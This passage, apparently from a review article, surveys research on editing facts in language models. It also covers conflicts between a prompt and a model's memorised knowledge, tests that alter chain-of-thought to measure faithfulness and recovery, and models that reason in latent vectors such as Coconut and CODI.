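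Many of the intermediate answers counted as wrong were probably missing or badly marked rather than false. Rewarding the model for the number of steps, regardless of whether the intermediate answers were correct, raised the share of correct ones from 29.7% to 78.2%. The final score hardly changed, so the model evidently didn't need a complete, correctly labelled written path to find the answer.

The finished model often didn't need to combine facts, because in 1,852 of the 3,000 cases the final answer appears in one of the edits in the prompt. It got 99.6% of these cases right, and 98.3% with the largest number of irrelevant edits added. Combined with its overall scores, these figures imply that it got about 97% and 85% of the remaining cases right. Those scores are still high, and they better measure whether the model can use a new fact to reach an answer the prompt doesn't state.

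One of the paper's examples shows a different kind of error. An edit makes NASA the manufacturer of the Volkswagen Caddy, and the model must say where the manufacturer has its headquarters. Reason-KE, an earlier version of the method, answered "Houston" instead of Washington. It had applied the edit and written down NASA, but then got an unedited fact about NASA wrong, which can happen in any reasoning chain. Wu and colleagues instead treat the error as old knowledge overriding the edit.

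### Prompts that contradict what the model learned

A person correcting a chatbot usually just states the new fact. The model must treat it as true, identify which part of the question it affects, and rely on stored knowledge for the rest. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, point out that the position of the new fact matters here too. The question "If Paris were in Spain, what language would Parisians speak?" names Paris, so the premise plainly applies. If the question is "If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?", the model has to recall that the tower is in Paris before it can tell that the premise is relevant.

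GPT-4o and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode answered yes-or-no questions about causes. When the prompt repeated something the models already knew, such as that excessive rain causes flooding, accuracy was between 90% and 100%. When it added something new, such as that rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, accuracy without further training was between 60% and 75%. When it contradicted their knowledge, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, and fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples improved this only slightly.

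The contradictory questions may partly explain the near-chance scores. In one, the premise is that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, and the question is whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. The expected answer is "yes", but the prompt includes no instruction to ignore the fact that too much water kills a cactus, so "no" is a reasonable reply. MQuAKE questions are less ambiguous because the edit replaces one name with another, and Wu and colleagues' much smaller model learned to handle those well. The near-chance scores are therefore weak evidence that reasoning models can't combine a contradictory premise with stored facts.

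How often models favour memory over the prompt varies between experiments. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares earlier experiments on single facts. Models kept their memorised answer 47% of the time when researchers had simply swapped a name in a passage, but followed the text 96% of the time when it was fluent and written to support the false claim. This may be one reason why Gao and colleagues' invented news stories worked better than bare statements of the edit.

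A convincing passage can also influence a model too much. The same paper cites a test in which GPT-5.2 was supposed to answer from memory. Its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt included a plausible passage that contradicted that memory. *Task Matters* (2025) likewise found that conflict between the passage and the model's memory lowered scores in every kind of task that required knowledge, whichever source was right. Both errors matter when a fact is edited, because some answers should change and others should stay the same.

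Most of these tests require a model to accept something false. *ReCon* (2026) avoids this by finding multi-hop questions that a model gets wrong from memory and supplying documents that consistently support the right answer. A model that keeps its original answer despite these documents is repeating a mistake, so its answer can't be defended as healthy scepticism.

### Changing a step the model has written

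How a model should treat a changed fact depends on where the change appears. If the user's prompt says that Kurt Cobain performed "Imagine" and asks who the performer's spouse is, the model should accept the premise and answer "Courtney Love". If a researcher inserts the same claim into the model's own reasoning, the model should correct it as an error, because nobody asked the model to assume it was true.

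In 2023, Lanham and co-authors inserted mistakes into models' written reasoning to test whether the answers depended on it. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) applies this kind of test to two models that answer questions about sound recordings. Another language model writes an error into the reasoning, and the tested model continues from there. If its answer stays the same, the reasoning counts as unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached the answer. Both models often changed their answers after an error, so their reasoning passed the test.

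For a model that can correct itself, that scoring rule is too simple. Suppose a researcher changes "John Lennon" to "Kurt Cobain" in the first step and deletes everything after it. The model could then do one of three things:

| Outcome | What the model writes next | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| It follows the altered step | Cobain was married to Courtney Love | Courtney Love |
| It corrects the step | Wait, John Lennon performed "Imagine" | Yoko Ono |
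| It ignores the step | The spouse is Yoko Ono | Yoko Ono |

When researchers insert an error into a model's reasoning, the final answer is the same whether the model corrects the error or ignores it, so they have to read the continuation to tell which happened. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserts an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of the reasoning, then checks the continuation and the final answer separately.

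#### How often reasoning models recover

The largest of these experiments is by von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They tested nine open reasoning models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine could solve. They cut each model's reasoning at five points, between 10% and 90% of the way through, changed it, and had the same model continue eight times. A model passed if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. They repeated the test on 231 science and 326 logic problems.

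Some changes were harmful, such as a faulty step or an invented mathematical rule. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number 12 less than nine times the original. The inserted "fact" was that the difference is always 10. Other changes were random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, or a rewording that kept the meaning.

The models nearly always recovered. Larger ones did better, and early changes did more damage than late ones. But the test used only problems that every model could already solve, and a math problem contains most of what a model needs to check its work. To reject Cobain as the performer of "Imagine", a model would have to recall from its weights that Lennon performed it. The recovery rate for chains of stored facts could therefore be quite different.

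#### Why a correction doesn't make the text idle

Von Recum and colleagues' other results suggest that the written steps matter, even though the models could reach the right answer whatever the researchers did to those steps. Irrelevant and misleading insertions could lengthen the reasoning by more than 200%, so the models were clearly reacting to them. The models often expressed doubt, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check", before making a correction.

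Accuracy fell when the reasoning was reworded to keep its content but remove many of these expressions. This is even stronger evidence that the models' answers depend on the text, since a change of style would otherwise have made no difference.

A model that writes "Wait, John Lennon performed Imagine" must have processed the false name to correct it. Its answer may then depend on the correction, which is also written text. Researchers could test this by replacing the correction too, say with a third performer, and having the model continue. They could also make the model answer immediately after the altered step. If it answered "Courtney Love" then but "Yoko Ono" when allowed to continue, the correction must have affected its answer.

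A model may detect the error internally without mentioning it in its output. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* therefore combines altered steps, including swapped entities in logic puzzles, with measurements of the model's hidden states. An answer that follows the altered step shows that the text can determine the answer, but the model might still have reached its original answer through a shortcut that it didn't write out, and produced the written steps alongside it.

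### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Some experimental models, such as Coconut and CODI, reason step by step without writing words. Normally a model turns its last hidden state into a token, which becomes the next input. These experimental models feed the hidden state back in directly. The information still returns to the first layer, as it does with a written step, but reading it requires special tools.

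Coconut and CODI both learn from written reasoning. Coconut gradually replaces the written steps with vectors during training. CODI trains one model to reason in either words or vectors, and pushes its hidden state just before the answer to be the same in both cases.

#### A bridge that is readable in six places

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a small CODI model with three layers on chains of arithmetic. The model receives numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and has to compute

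s₁ = x₁, sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50),

where "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. In a two-hop problem, s₂ is the bridge and s₃ is the answer.

s₂ was readable with the logit lens at all six vector steps, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. To test whether the model used it, Liang and Pan changed x₂, which made the answer wrong, and then restored single hidden states from the original run. Restoring the state after the second layer at the marker that opens the reasoning corrected every answer. Restoring the first vector step corrected about 80%, and restoring the second corrected up to about 70%. Restoring a later step corrected none, although s₂ was just as readable there. The later copies seem to have had no effect on the answer, at least on their own.

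With three hops, the model formed both intermediate values. With four or more, usually only the last one or two were readable. Liang and Pan connect this to the choice of 50 as the modulus. If xₜ is 10, then both 3 and 8 lead to 31, because 3 × 10 + 1 = 31 and 8 × 10 + 1 = 81, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 50. Such steps erase information about the earlier numbers, so a model can often do well by attending only to the end of the chain. When 50 was replaced with a prime number, which almost never causes this loss, the model's accuracy dropped and the intermediate values were no longer readable. Kohli and colleagues found a similar shortcut in their looped models, whose answers to long chains depended mainly on the last few relations.

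#### Vectors that the model doesn't need

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested whether Coconut and CODI need their reasoning vectors. They trained versions based on GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B to use six vectors, then forced them to answer after fewer. On two sets of logic puzzles, which ask whether something belongs to a category given a chain of "is a" statements, the models almost always gave the same answer with no vectors as with all six. Models that reasoned in words needed 47% to 98% of their written reasoning to reach their final answer.

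On one of these sets, the GPT-2 version of Coconut scored 98.0%, compared with 76.0% for a model trained to answer immediately. But only Coconut had been trained on worked solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore used the same data to train single models that could answer either immediately or after intermediate steps in words or vectors. Coconut's advantage over immediate answers disappeared, so it had come from the training rather than the extra steps.

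On arithmetic word problems, by contrast, the models did need some of their vectors, and the expected working was often readable in them. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The results 30, 40 and 70 appeared in that order in Coconut's vectors. The researchers could recover a complete expected solution for up to 65% to 93% of the problems that the models answered correctly, and for a smaller share of those they got wrong.

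A number that can be decoded from the vectors might still play no part in the answer, so they also changed the problems and checked whether the decoded steps changed to match. They could verify a set of steps this way for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. This is good evidence that the vectors track the calculation, but Liang and Pan's patching is stronger evidence that the answer depends on the vectors.

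All these problems supply their facts in the prompt, but a model answering the query about "Imagine" would have to feed back a vector for Kurt Cobain and then use it to recall his marriage from its weights. Fu and colleagues' looped model often failed at this kind of lookup because its vector for the bridge entity wasn't similar enough to the embedding of the entity's name. Coconut and CODI could have the same problem, since they also don't convert the vector into a word.
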